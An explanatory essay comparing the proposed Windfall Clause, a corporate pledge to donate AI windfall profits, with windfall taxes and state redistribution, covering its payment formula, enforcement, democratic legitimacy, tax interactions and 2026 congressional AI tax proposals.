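# The Windfall Clause compared with taxation and state redistribution of AI profits

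## What the Windfall Clause promises and how it differs from a tax

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which a company working on artificial intelligence (AI) promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The proposal measures those profits against gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of the world's economies. Substantial obligations would begin once a firm's annual pre-tax profit reached about 1% of GWP. The proposal defines windfall profits as profits on this scale, which is far above what any company earns today.

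The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the *Windfall Clause* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Six researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute then developed it into a plan in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020), which contains a payment formula, a legal argument and three rough designs for spending the money. OpenAI was among the project's funders. In the paper, a signatory is a firm that agrees to the Clause, and the distributor is the body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on.

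O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI could concentrate wealth. If machines replace labour, more of a company's income goes to its owners and less to wages, and ownership is already concentrated. Digital industries also tend towards a few dominant firms, and AI systems that can apply what they learn in one field to another favour companies that operate in many fields. At the extreme, people could become unemployable through no fault of their own, and poorer countries could lose the chance to develop through low-wage manufacturing. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the Clause as a measure for a narrow set of unlikely scenarios, but argue that a nontrivial chance of lasting unemployment is reason enough to prepare. They also say that they support public solutions and that the Clause could not be sufficient on its own.

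### The windfall function

The windfall function is the formula that sets how much a signatory owes at each level of profit. As with income tax, each marginal rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Yearly profit as a share of GWP | Marginal rate | Share of total profit owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
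| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.8% |

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the clause with a firm that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the OECD projects world output of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1%, or $24.12 billion, on the next $2.412 trillion, which brings its profit to 1% of world output. It owes 20%, or $464 billion, on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of the firm's profit, and about 95% of it is owed on profit above 1% of world output.

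The $488 billion figure depends heavily on the OECD's projection of world output in 2060, which may not account for advanced AI, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges. An AI boom large enough to produce a $5 trillion profit might well enlarge the whole economy too. If world output in 2060 were twice the projected figure, the same profit would be just under 1% of GWP, the 20% rate would not apply, and the firm would owe about $45 billion. The formula was designed to work this way, so that obligations would depend on a firm's profit relative to the world economy and not on its profit in dollars. But the Clause could therefore raise little if AI firms grow very rich while everyone else grows moderately richer.

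*The Windfall Clause* presents its function as a sketch that is "unlikely to be optimal", and puts more weight on the reasons for the function's shape than on the rates. Because the rates are marginal, a signatory always keeps more by earning more, so the function gives it no incentive to hold its profits down. The 1% band lets the signatory and the distributor get used to the routine while the sums are small. It is set at roughly what a typical company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms by revenue, already gives to charity. Early payments also have legal value, because a firm that has been paying for years would find it hard to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

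The clause could also base payments on a firm's market value, which is harder to reduce through accounting than profit, though a firm might owe money in a year of losses. A signatory could hand over shares instead of cash. Or the contract could cap each investor's returns and require the firm to give away the excess, much as OpenAI's for-profit arm then limited its first investors to a hundred times their investment.

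### NVIDIA in the second bracket

In 2020 the brackets were nearly empty. O’Keefe and colleagues found one existing firm in the second bracket or above, the state-owned oil company Saudi Aramco. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, stood at about 0.06% of GWP. (A page later they write that no firm yet earns enough to owe anything, which is true only if Aramco does not count.)

NVIDIA, the American designer of AI chips, has since crossed the threshold, with a profit before tax of roughly $264 billion in the twelve months to October 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reported income before tax of $141.4 billion for the six months to July. For the quarter to October it reported net income of $65.3 billion, or about $79 billion before tax at the 16% to 18% rate it expects for the year. Its revenue in the quarter to January 2026 was $68.1 billion, which would give a profit of about $44 billion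 at the operating margins of the quarters on either side, 63% and 66%. Two of the three figures are estimates, but an error of several billion dollars would not move the firm to a different bracket.

The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in April, puts world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates. The fund's October forecasts put it above $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart that ranks countries by output. On the October figure, the second bracket starts at $128 billion and the third at $1.28 trillion. NVIDIA's profit is about 0.21% of world output. If the company had signed the clause, it would owe 1% of the $136 billion above the $128 billion threshold, which is about $1.4 billion, or half a percent of its profit.

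The amount owed at this level depends a good deal on how world output is measured. The IMF also publishes world output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. By that measure, the 2026 total is $222.8 trillion, and NVIDIA would still be in the second bracket, but barely, and would owe about $0.4 billion. The 2020 report leaves the estimate of GWP to a designated body such as the World Bank and predicts few costly disputes over it, but a contract would have to name the exact series.

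NVIDIA may also not be the kind of firm the clause was meant for, since it earns its money mainly by selling chips to companies that build and run AI systems. Its profit in the half-year to July included $23.7 billion in gains on shares it holds in other companies. The report's definition of profit, income before income taxes, would count those gains. With or without them, NVIDIA would need roughly five times its present profit to reach the 20% rate.

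### Signing while the promise is cheap

The main reason to sign early is that a firm will more readily promise a fortune it doubts it will ever have. O'Keefe and colleagues explain this by expected cost, which is the payment if the Clause is triggered, multiplied by the probability of that happening and discounted because the payment lies far in the future. Suppose that a firm in 2020 had seen a 1% chance of owing the example's $488 billion in 2060, and had discounted future money at 8% a year. Promising that payment would have cost it about $225 million in present terms. The expected cost is higher for a firm already close to the threshold, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that firms with better odds of a windfall might reasonably commit to smaller payments.

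In return for signing, a firm could hope for goodwill among customers and an easier time recruiting researchers who care how their work is used. The pledge might also protect it from the state. *The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good* suggests that governments may be less likely to tax heavily or expropriate a firm that has already promised to share.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a technical report, makes a more surprising argument for signing early. It uses a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which rival teams race to build transformative AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In this model, as long as no clear leader has emerged, it is often possible to find a Clause that makes the outcome safer and raises every firm's expected payoff. In theory, such a Clause can even guarantee full safety. This is probably because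 a smaller prize for the winner gives every team less reason to cut corners. The model is stylised, and real firms may not see their odds the way the model assumes, but the result counters the suspicion that no self-interested company would ever join.

Company law could still be an obstacle, because directors owe their shareholders a duty to act in the company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law of Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated, permits the pledge because its courts defer to directors on charitable gifts as long as the gifts are reasonable. They argue that reasonableness should be judged by the expected cost on the day of signing, not by what the company ends up paying decades later. They compare the pledge to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked modest then and brought him more than $5.3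 billion before tax when he exercised them in 2012 and 2013. They concede that a court might depart from precedent over such a novel contract. A board that signed at NVIDIA's present level of profit would also have to make a slightly different case, since some payment would be certain from the first year, though half a percent of profit is not an extravagant gift.

No firm appears to have signed the Windfall Clause. The 2020 report names no signatory. When the Future of Humanity Institute announced the report, it planned several months of further discussion with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies. No AI company seems to have announced a binding pledge of this kind since.

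### The pledge beside a tax

The Clause resembles a tax in size. Its 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate, and O'Keefe and colleagues describe the obligations of a firm with windfall profits as rising towards "a second layer of taxation". The nearest public equivalent is a windfall tax, a compulsory extra tax on profits above a level that the law treats as normal. That level is usually far lower than 1% of GWP, so "windfall" means something different in each case. A government can spend the proceeds of a windfall tax like any other revenue or put them into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund held for the benefit of citizens, such as the one Norway built from its oil income.

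| | Windfall Clause | Windfall tax |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposes it | The firm, on itself, by contract | A legislature, by statute |
| Whom it binds | Signatories, and their affiliates if the contract covers them | Every firm within the reach of the law |
| Who enforces it | The distributor, as the other party to the contract, through the courts | A tax authority with powers of audit and penalty |
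| Who receives the money | The distributor, for the purposes in the contract | The treasury, or a sovereign wealth fund |
| Who can change it | The signatory and the distributor, by agreement | The legislature, at any time |

The pledge's plainest weakness is that it binds only the companies that sign it. A company that doesn't sign owes nothing and can invest what its rival gives away. *The Windfall Clause* argues that the heavy rates fall only on firms so far ahead that they can afford them. This is plausible for a firm whose profits reach 5% of gross world product, but less so for two rivals that each earn a little over 1%. A tax binds both rivals, at least if they are in the same country. It also applies at much lower profits. NVIDIA booked $23.4 billion in income tax for the six months to July 2026, while under the Clause it would have owed about $1.4 billion for a whole year.

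Enforcement is harder to judge because no one has tried it. A distributor could sue, but it would be suing the source of its own income, and it would have no inspectors. The Windfall Clause would have signatories report the profits of the whole corporate group on one statement, so that a firm could not avoid its obligation by booking earnings in a subsidiary that never signed. Tax authorities face the same manoeuvre, but they have far more staff and legal power to fight it.

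Tax revenue passes through a public budget and mainly serves the citizens of the country that collects it, whereas money from the Windfall Clause would by default go to a distributor that serves people worldwide. The proposal favors giving those people a say, possibly by letting them elect some of the distributor's decision-makers. It also suggests that, as an inducement to sign, firms might have some influence over how the distributor spends the money, which taxpayers don't get by right.

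The Windfall Clause is a contract, and it is meant to be hard to change. It should bind a firm even when breaking it would be most profitable, and a signatory that has become one of the richest organisations in the world could not lobby for its repeal as it could with a tax. But a few company directors and a charity would be setting terms today for an economy that none of them can foresee, and voters could not amend those terms as they could a tax law. A legislature could still tax the signatory, since no private contract can take away that power.

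## The argument that elected governments should decide

O’Keefe and colleagues answer a list of objections to the Clause. One is that governments should simply tax windfall profits and spend the money themselves. In steps, the argument is:

1. Payments under the Clause would be large enough to shape public life. They could settle which schools and hospitals have money, or whether people without work have an income.
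2. Decisions of that kind need democratic authority.
3. A contract between a company and a charity has no such authority.
4. So a legislature should tax the money and decide how to spend it.

The first step is hard to dispute. The $488 billion that a signatory would owe in the report's example is more than 140 times what the Gates Foundation gave in grants in 2011. The second step needs more defence, because companies and rich people make decisions that shape public life all the time, and few people think those decisions require a vote.

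### Reich on foundations

The political theorist Rob Reich made such a defence in a 2013 essay for Boston Review, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite. He argues that a foundation such as the Gateses' has no voters who can remove its leaders and no customers who can leave, and that grant recipients have little reason to criticise their funders. Reich accepts that people may spend their own money as they like, but argues that a foundation's money is partly the public's, because the donors paid less tax when they gave it. By his figures, tax subsidies for charitable giving cost the US Treasury about $53.7 billion in 2011.

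A payment under the Clause could receive the same subsidy. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, American companies could deduct donations of up to 10% of their taxable income, and the $488 billion payment in the example is just under 10% of profit. If the distributor counted as a charity, and taxable income matched reported profit, the Treasury would lose about $100 billion at a 21% tax rate.

Reich would keep foundations because, he argues, they can pay for things that most voters would not, and can run long, risky experiments that governments or companies later expand, as happened with Andrew Carnegie's public libraries. Neither defence suits a windfall fund very well. In his reply to critics, *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich sees no pressing need to cap the size of foundations, because the Gates Foundation's $3 billion a year is "puny" beside the $600 billion that the United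 States spends on schools. A fund with $488 billion a year would be comparable in size to that school spending, and far too big to count as an experiment.

Larry Kramer, then the new president of the Hewlett Foundation, answered Reich in Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*. He argued that foundations are informally accountable because they depend on their reputations and know that legislators can act against them. He also thought Reich's real complaint was about wealth, since a rich person who spends directly on politics has the same power as a foundation and discloses less.

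Kramer's point about wealth is the better defence of the Clause. If no legislature passes a tax, the windfall stays with the shareholders, who are also unelected. The democratic argument is then a good reason to tax, but it counts against the pledge only if the pledge makes a tax less likely. The pledge might do so, since O'Keefe and colleagues offer firms some protection from heavy taxation as a reason to sign.

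Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, thought Reich had conceded too much to the rich. In *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* she proposes cutting the tax advantages of foundations and putting the money into a public contest, open to anyone, in which a jury or a lottery picks the winners. A windfall fund could use the same method. This would take spending decisions away from the company and a board of experts, but it would not give them to an elected government.

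### Elections for a fund

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that measures from democratic institutions are often more legitimate than private ones, and that firms might comply better with a tax because states have more resources and power. They still favor the Clause, mostly for practical reasons such as the difficulty of passing a tax and the narrow reach of national spending.

Proponents of the Windfall Clause also try to give the distributor some of the authority that a private body lacks. For accountability, they propose to stop managers from misusing the money by requiring written reasons for major decisions, approval of each transaction by at least two people, rewards for whistleblowers, and a legal duty to act for the beneficiaries. For legitimacy, they propose giving the beneficiaries a voice. People might elect some or all of the managers, international organisations might influence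 the spending, and some or all individuals might have the right to challenge the fund's management in court.

This meets the objection only in part. Rules against misuse keep managers honest, but an honest manager can still choose hospitals over schools without asking anyone. A right to sue lets beneficiaries hold the fund to its purposes, but not change them. Elections would go further, but the electorate would be most of the world's adults. No electoral roll exists for them, and some governments would not let their citizens vote freely. Under the Clause, a company and a charity would also have to decide by contract who may stand and whether poor countries get more. Without elections, the fund would resemble a ministry that no parliament oversees, but holding them would make it a new international institution, and it is not obvious why a company should found one.

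The problem is smaller if the fund has less to decide. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a distributor could pass money to national governments. It could also pay everyone the same amount. $488 billion divided among ten billion people is about $49 each, which is not much, but no manager would have to choose between hospitals and schools.

None of this would give the public a say over the AI itself. O'Keefe and colleagues say explicitly that the Clause distributes profits without changing who controls the AI. They sympathise with the view that everyone should have a say in how such a powerful tool is used, but leave the question to others. Even if a signatory paid in shares, the shares would carry no votes. A tax alone wouldn't give the public a say either, although a government that taxes a company can also regulate it.

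The Windfall Clause offers little reassurance to people who worry mainly about the power of AI companies. One alternative would spread control through a fund that buys shares in these companies and gives people votes they cannot sell. Boards would probably resist with a "poison pill", a defence that commonly stops a buyer at 10% to 15% of the shares.

### Larks on managers

The Clause might even increase the power of the people who run those companies, as a writer who goes by Larks argued in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023). Ordinarily a chief executive can spend only a small part of a company's profits freely, and the rest belongs to shareholders, including pension funds and people with index funds. Larks expected that under the Clause managers would in practice choose where the donations went. They could not spend the money on personal luxuries, but they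 could fund their political causes, which many very rich people value nearly as much.

A founder who owns 10% of the company in the $5 trillion example has a $500 billion share of the profit before tax. The Clause reduces that share to $451 billion, but if the founder also controls the donations, he or she directs a total of $939 billion. Larks concluded that the Clause could make companies race harder, because the winner would have more to spend and the losers would hate to see a rival spend it.

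One commenter in the thread pointed out that all the sketches in the 2020 report send the money to a body the developer does not control. Larks replied that the concern was what companies would probably do in practice. No signatory had set up a binding trust, and managers would have a lot of discretion over the design of one. Larks was also asked whether board oversight would help, and thought it would stop only the worst abuses, since technology companies often have weak boards and founders with extra votes.

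The 2020 report defines the distributor as the other party to the contract, so Larks is wrong if the claim is that the proposal hands the money to the chief executive. But the report also suggests letting firms have "some influence" over the spending, and its legal section finds that Delaware courts allow managers to give company money to their favourite charities. In one case the courts let a company pay for a museum to house its chief executive's art collection. A firm that signed first and chose its distributor later could do much of what Larks feared. Larks's remedy of fixing the beneficiaries in advance would prevent most of this.

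### Getting every rival to sign

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack, addresses the problem of rivals that stay out by making the Clause an assurance contract, which takes effect only if all the competitors sign. No firm then risks giving money away while a rival keeps its own, so each firm only has to consider whether it would be better off if all of them signed than if none did.

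In their model, a firm's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the firm with the highest score wins the race. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the probability of avoiding disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. Enmity measures how much a firm minds losing. At an enmity of 0.5, a rival's safe victory is half as bad as a disaster.

For two firms with that enmity and the paper's medium setting for how hard the technology is to build, the equations give a 23% chance of disaster without a Clause and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each firm. If both pledge the entire prize, the winner and the loser end up with the same thing, so neither has a reason to cut corners and the risk of disaster falls to zero. Each firm's payoff is then 1 minus its dislike of seeing the money donated, so each gains from signing if it considers the donation less than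 about 42% as bad as a disaster. That limit is higher when there are more rivals or when rivals mind losing more.

The pledge in the 2020 report is much smaller than that. If the same two firms pledged 10% of the prize, roughly the share owed in the $5 trillion example, and considered the donation 40% as bad as a disaster, the risk of disaster in the model would fall only from 22.9% to 21.6%. Unanimity is also hard to achieve, because a single refusal cancels the Clause for everyone.

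The model also indicates that a company would want to leave the Clause if it were so far ahead that it could take full safety precautions anyway, because it would gain nothing from the Clause and lose part of its prize. Bova and colleagues find that a winner who signed early will usually prefer the original terms to no Clause, but will want weaker ones. That comparison applies to firms still in the race. By the time the payment is due, the race is over and the winner has already benefited from the other firms' caution.

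### Escaping a debt of trillions

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike wrote in 2020 that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the Clause for a single year. The people drafting the contract today might have $10 million, a millionth as much. Leike looked for precedents and found none with a gap close to this size. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's allegedly spent several million dollars suing two activists who had about £30,000. The activists lost, even though that gap was less than a thousand to one.

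Leike's figures fit a much harsher contract than the one in the 2020 report. Under the report's windfall function and the OECD's projection for 2060, a firm with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $1.7 trillion, so spending more than that to avoid one year's payment would make no sense. This narrows the gap about sixfold, which hardly matters. One reader made the better objection that legal spending has diminishing returns. After the first few billion dollars, another billion buys few new arguments, and the result depends on the judge and the evidence. But a company can spend money on things other than lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues list bribing or threatening judges and lawmakers among the ways a signatory might defeat the Clause.

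O'Keefe replied to Leike by proposing several contract terms. The Clause should name one recipient or a few, because billions of people with a few dollars each at stake would struggle to organise a lawsuit. A fee-shifting term would make the company pay the other side's lawyers. Covenants like those in loan agreements could govern the company's accounts and where it has its legal home. O'Keefe thought the best option would be to turn the right to payment into a security that its holders could trade. A distributor could presumably then sell part of its claim to pay for a lawsuit, and the buyers would have their own reasons to fight, though they would also keep some of the windfall.

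Much of Leike's argument also applies to taxes, as he noted when he complained that the big internet companies pay hardly any. A firm facing a $1.7 trillion tax bill would also hire lawyers to reduce it. But when a company finds a loophole in a tax, the legislature can close it for later years without the company's consent, even if the company lobbies against the change. Accounting may favour the Clause slightly, since it relies on the profit that a company reports to investors, which managers usually want to look high, while they want taxable income to look low. Still, NVIDIA's income tax is about 17% of its profit, which suggests that very profitable companies do not always avoid tax. A tax looks more reliable than the Clause, provided that a legislature passes one.

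### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a promise similar to the Clause and later replaced it. In 2019 OpenAI, until then a non-profit, added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, with anything above the caps going to the non-profit. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the non-profit's board managed the for-profit arm, and only a minority of board members could have a financial interest in it. Those members could not take part in decisions such as payouts to investors.

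In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint its directors. It also received a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

The exchange leaves the non-profit better off unless OpenAI becomes extremely valuable. Under the cap, the non-profit would have received nothing until investors reached their limits, and everything after that. With the shares, it has about a quarter of the company's value at every level. Leaving the warrant aside, the shares are worth more until the company's total value reaches about 1.35 times the sum of the investors' caps. Above that, in the extreme outcome the Windfall Clause is meant for, the non-profit would have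 received more under the cap.

In OpenAI's case, the parties agreed on new terms, without needing a loophole or a trillion dollars in legal fees. The same board was responsible for both the non-profit and the for-profit arm. A distributor under the Clause would have to be more independent than that to be able to refuse new terms.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, provided the outside check. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control. The two officials then let the October version go ahead in return for commitments on safety and governance. That version kept the non-profit's formal control but removed the cap. O'Keefe and colleagues had doubted this kind of oversight because usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its funds, and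 attorneys general have little incentive to do so. They suggested also giving a third party a contractual right to sue. In OpenAI's case the attorneys general did act, and since both hold elected office, voters had an indirect part in the outcome. But only voters in two American states had that part, although OpenAI had made its promise to humanity.

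## How the pledge would combine with national taxes

A signatory would still owe ordinary taxes, and the donation might come on top of them. The donation might also shrink if a government introduced a windfall tax, or it might lead governments not to introduce one. O'Keefe and colleagues consider all of these outcomes, partly in footnotes, but they leave taxes out of the windfall function because the subject is too complex.

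### Paying both

If the firm with $5 trillion in profit is American and pays the full federal rate of 21%, it owes $1,050 billion in tax. The Congressional Budget Office expects the government to collect $404 billion from all companies in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. The Clause adds $488 billion, for a total of $1,538 billion, or 31% of profit. If the firm could deduct the whole donation, its tax would fall by about $103 billion, so the Treasury would in effect pay a fifth of the donation.

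American law no longer allows quite that much. The 10% ceiling still applies, and since 2026 a company can deduct only the part of its gifts above 1% of taxable income. This floor cuts the saving in the example to about $92 billion. The floor matters more for smaller signatories. A firm with profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP never owes more than 0.9% of its profit under the Clause, so it can deduct nothing unless it makes other large gifts. NVIDIA would be in that position today. The ceiling starts to limit the deduction when profit passes about 1.9% of GWP, just above the level in the example. A firm with profits of 5% of GWP would owe 16% of its profit and could deduct only slightly more than half of that.

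These sums assume that taxable income equals reported profit, but the two often differ widely. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. At Microsoft's rate, the $5 trillion firm would pay $120 billion in tax, about a quarter of what it would owe under the Clause. If it got its tax that low through deductions, its taxable income would be about $570 billion, and the ceiling would limit its deductible gifts to $57 billion. A firm that is good at avoiding tax would therefore owe much more under the Clause than in tax, and the deduction would offset little of what it gave.

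Under US tax law, companies can deduct gifts only to charities organised in the United States. If the charity is a trust, fund or foundation rather than a corporation, it must also use the money within the country. A gift to one distributor outlined in 2020, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, would therefore not be deductible. Companies can deduct gifts to an incorporated American charity that spends abroad, as long as the charity controls its own spending. Tax law gives a signatory a reason to put the distributor in the United States, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues suggest spreading the money over trusts in several countries to guard against seizure.

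### What the two together do to investment

In a comment on *FHI Report*, O'Keefe's EA Forum post announcing the proposal, Larks objected that the combined burden would deter good investments. Larks imagined a moderately risky project that returns 20% before tax. A 25% corporate tax and a 50% payment under the Clause would leave 5%, or 7.5% if the donation is deductible. Both are below the 10% that O'Keefe and colleagues take as a typical cost of capital for internet software firms, so the company would not invest.

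But the 50% rate applies only to profit above 10% of GWP, and O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any firm reaching that level. At the 20% rate the project would return 11%, or 12% with a deduction, compared with 15% without the Clause, and the company would still go ahead. It would drop projects that return between about 13% and 18% before tax, but this loss is much smaller than the one Larks described.

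If a firm can deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, a flat levy reduces the cost and the return by the same share, so the rate of return doesn't change. American tax law currently allows immediate deduction for much equipment. The Clause instead uses reported profit, which spreads the cost over years. According to an endnote in the 2020 report, the accounting rules may need work so that the Clause does not penalize reinvestment.

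Larks's deeper objection came from economic theory. In the mid-1980s Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley showed that, in models where households plan for an unlimited future, the best long-run tax rate on income from capital is zero. In Judd's model this holds even if the government cares only about workers who own no capital. This is because the effect of the tax compounds. Someone who earns 5% a year on savings and loses a fifth of each year's return to tax ends up with 38% less after fifty years and 62% less after a hundred. People then save less, which leaves workers with less capital to use and lowers their wages. O'Keefe conceded that the report had not dealt with this adequately. The report had answered a different argument for a zero rate, which was that many shareholders are not rich.

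Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning re-examined the same models in a 2020 paper and found that the conclusion often does not follow. In Judd's model, the best long-run tax is positive whenever savers are fairly unwilling to shift spending between periods (an intertemporal elasticity of substitution below one). Such savers save more now if they expect higher taxes later. With more flexible savers, the best rate falls to zero, but possibly after centuries of high taxes. In Chamley's model, which caps the tax rate, the best policy can be to keep the rate at the cap forever.

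That reply makes the zero-tax result a weak reason to reject the Clause. The result also concerns the ordinary return on saving, whereas much of the profit of a firm that earned 1% of world output would probably be rent, meaning profit beyond what made the investment worthwhile. A levy on rent does little to discourage investment, but O'Keefe admitted that the Clause does not single out rents. In Brookings' *Future tax policy* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood would also treat AI that serves as productive capital differently from AI services sold to final users. They add that taxing the resources that highly autonomous AI systems accumulate may become desirable in the longer term.

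A signatory that pays both the pledge and tax would also look worse to new investors than a rival that pays only tax. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested the firm could donate shares instead of cash. Larks, a former equity analyst, replied that this makes little difference, because a company that must give away $1 billion in stock can spend $1 billion buying stock back. Exempting all shares issued after the signing would protect new investors, but founders could keep issuing exempt shares until the covered ones made up 1% of the company, and then buy those out. O'Keefe answered that later advice favoured issuing very junior shares at the signing and holding them in trust.

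### When a tax replaces the pledge

To avoid excessive taxation of the windfall, O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommend supersession, in which an appropriate tax would cancel all or part of what the signatory owes under the Clause. They think a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax should replace the Clause, but a badly designed national tax should not. Because a contract can hardly specify in advance which taxes qualify, they would let the signatory petition after a tax has passed, and an independent global body of legal and ethical experts could then decide.

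The decision would affect a lot of money. Suppose the firm's host country puts a 20% windfall tax on profits above 1% of GWP, matching the main bracket of the windfall function. In the $5 trillion example, the tax raises $464 billion. The contract could ignore the tax, subtract it from profit before calculating the donation, or credit it in full against the donation. The table leaves out the ordinary corporate tax.

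| Treatment of the new tax | Host country receives | Distributor receives | Firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | $464 billion | $488 billion | $952 billion |
| Subtracted from profit | $464 billion | $395 billion | $859 billion |
| Credited in full | $464 billion | $24 billion | $488 billion |

With a full credit, the firm pays the same amount as it would have without the tax, but 95% of the money goes to one state. The firm would have no reason to lobby against the tax, and the host government could collect $464 billion a year without costing its most valuable company anything. Some governments have exploited similar credits with "soak-up" taxes, which fall only on foreign companies that can credit the payment against their tax at home. The United States gives no credit for those taxes, and a Clause could include a similar rule.

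The judging body would need unusual independence, because it would be telling an elected legislature that its tax was not good enough to count while the signatory and the host government both pressed for the opposite ruling. Subtracting the tax from profit needs no judge and still leaves the distributor with most of its money, so it may be the better default, although it would raise the firm's total bill by $371 billion. The global tax that O'Keefe and colleagues would accept as a replacement does not exist, but the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with the economic effects of AI, has outlined one in *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*.

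### Whether signing keeps taxes away

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the Clause could bring companies lighter taxes, as well as good publicity at no extra cost wherever it merely replaces a tax. They also write that the Clause "is not intended to be a substitute for taxation schemes". Larks accused them of equivocating. O'Keefe replied that the statements are compatible, because a contract cannot legally stop a state from taxing but may make it less likely to. That reasoning is sound, but it means the pledge appeals to companies partly because it may make taxes less likely, which should worry everyone else. A footnote in the report concedes part of the drawback, which is that if the Clause replaces a later tax, the public makes that trade before it knows what the economy will look like.

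O'Keefe and colleagues cite the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga as a historical precedent for sharing a windfall. The company made huge profits from Congolese uranium while the atomic bomb was being developed. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government of the Belgian Congo 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The case suggests that companies expect such gifts to protect them, but it is weak evidence that they do, because this gift was never made. The independent Congolese state nationalised the company's operations about twenty years later.

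The Clause is a poor way for a firm to protect itself against a moderate tax. Even if signing ruled out the 20% windfall tax, the firm in the example would give away $488 billion to avoid paying $464 billion. Signing makes more sense as protection against something drastic, such as a law that takes half the firm's shares. If the firm saw a 50% chance of such a law, signing would have to reduce that chance to about 29% to pay for itself, leaving aside any deduction.

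### The premise of 2020

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues preferred a pledge partly because they did not expect "legally enforceable taxation and global distribution" of an AI windfall to be politically feasible. They also expected a tax to become harder to pass once a company had windfall profits to spend on lobbying, and cited Amazon's successful 2018 campaign against a small Seattle tax to help homeless people. In the forum discussion, O'Keefe added that a campaign for a pledge has to persuade only a handful of companies.

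By 2026 members of Congress had several plans. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes most of those below.

| Proposal | What it would take | Use of the money | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders, S. 4825 | Half the shares of AI companies | Payments and services for Americans | Bill, June 2026 |
| Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz | A smaller block of shares | A public trust | Academic proposal |
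| Representative Greg Casar, H.R. 10044 | A tax on tokens, the units of data that language models process | Public job programmes | Bill, August 2026 |
| Senator Ron Wyden | A share of data centre operators' receipts | Undecided, with priority for displaced workers | White paper, August 2026 |
| Representative Andrea Salinas, H.R. 10102 | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour that data centres use | Housing, public lands, infrastructure | Bill, August 2026 |
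| Senator Mark Kelly | Contributions from AI companies to an "AI Horizon Fund" | Workers and infrastructure | Policy roadmap, 2025 |

Congress appears to have passed none of them. They differ greatly in size. Salinas expects her electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office values his fund at $7 trillion, close to the $8 trillion that all the world's sovereign wealth funds together held when the 2020 report came out.

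Under Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half the total. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue another 100. Companies that issued more shares later would also owe the Treasury more, so the public stake could not shrink. The bill's definition of AI covers data centres, the chips in them, advanced robots and any model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. A seven-member commission, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and choose directors.

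The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year. For a $7 trillion fund, that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American. But the bill also bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would apparently have to come from dividends. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still unprofitable in October 2026, which makes large dividends from them unlikely for now.

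Sanders took up the idea of a tax paid in shares after seeing an article by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, according to a New York Times column excerpted on TaxProf Blog. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) call a tax the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*. Bearer-Friend explained on the Tax Notes podcast that they want the public's share to be noncontrolling. Their LPE Project article *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* supports the legality of a tax in shares by citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

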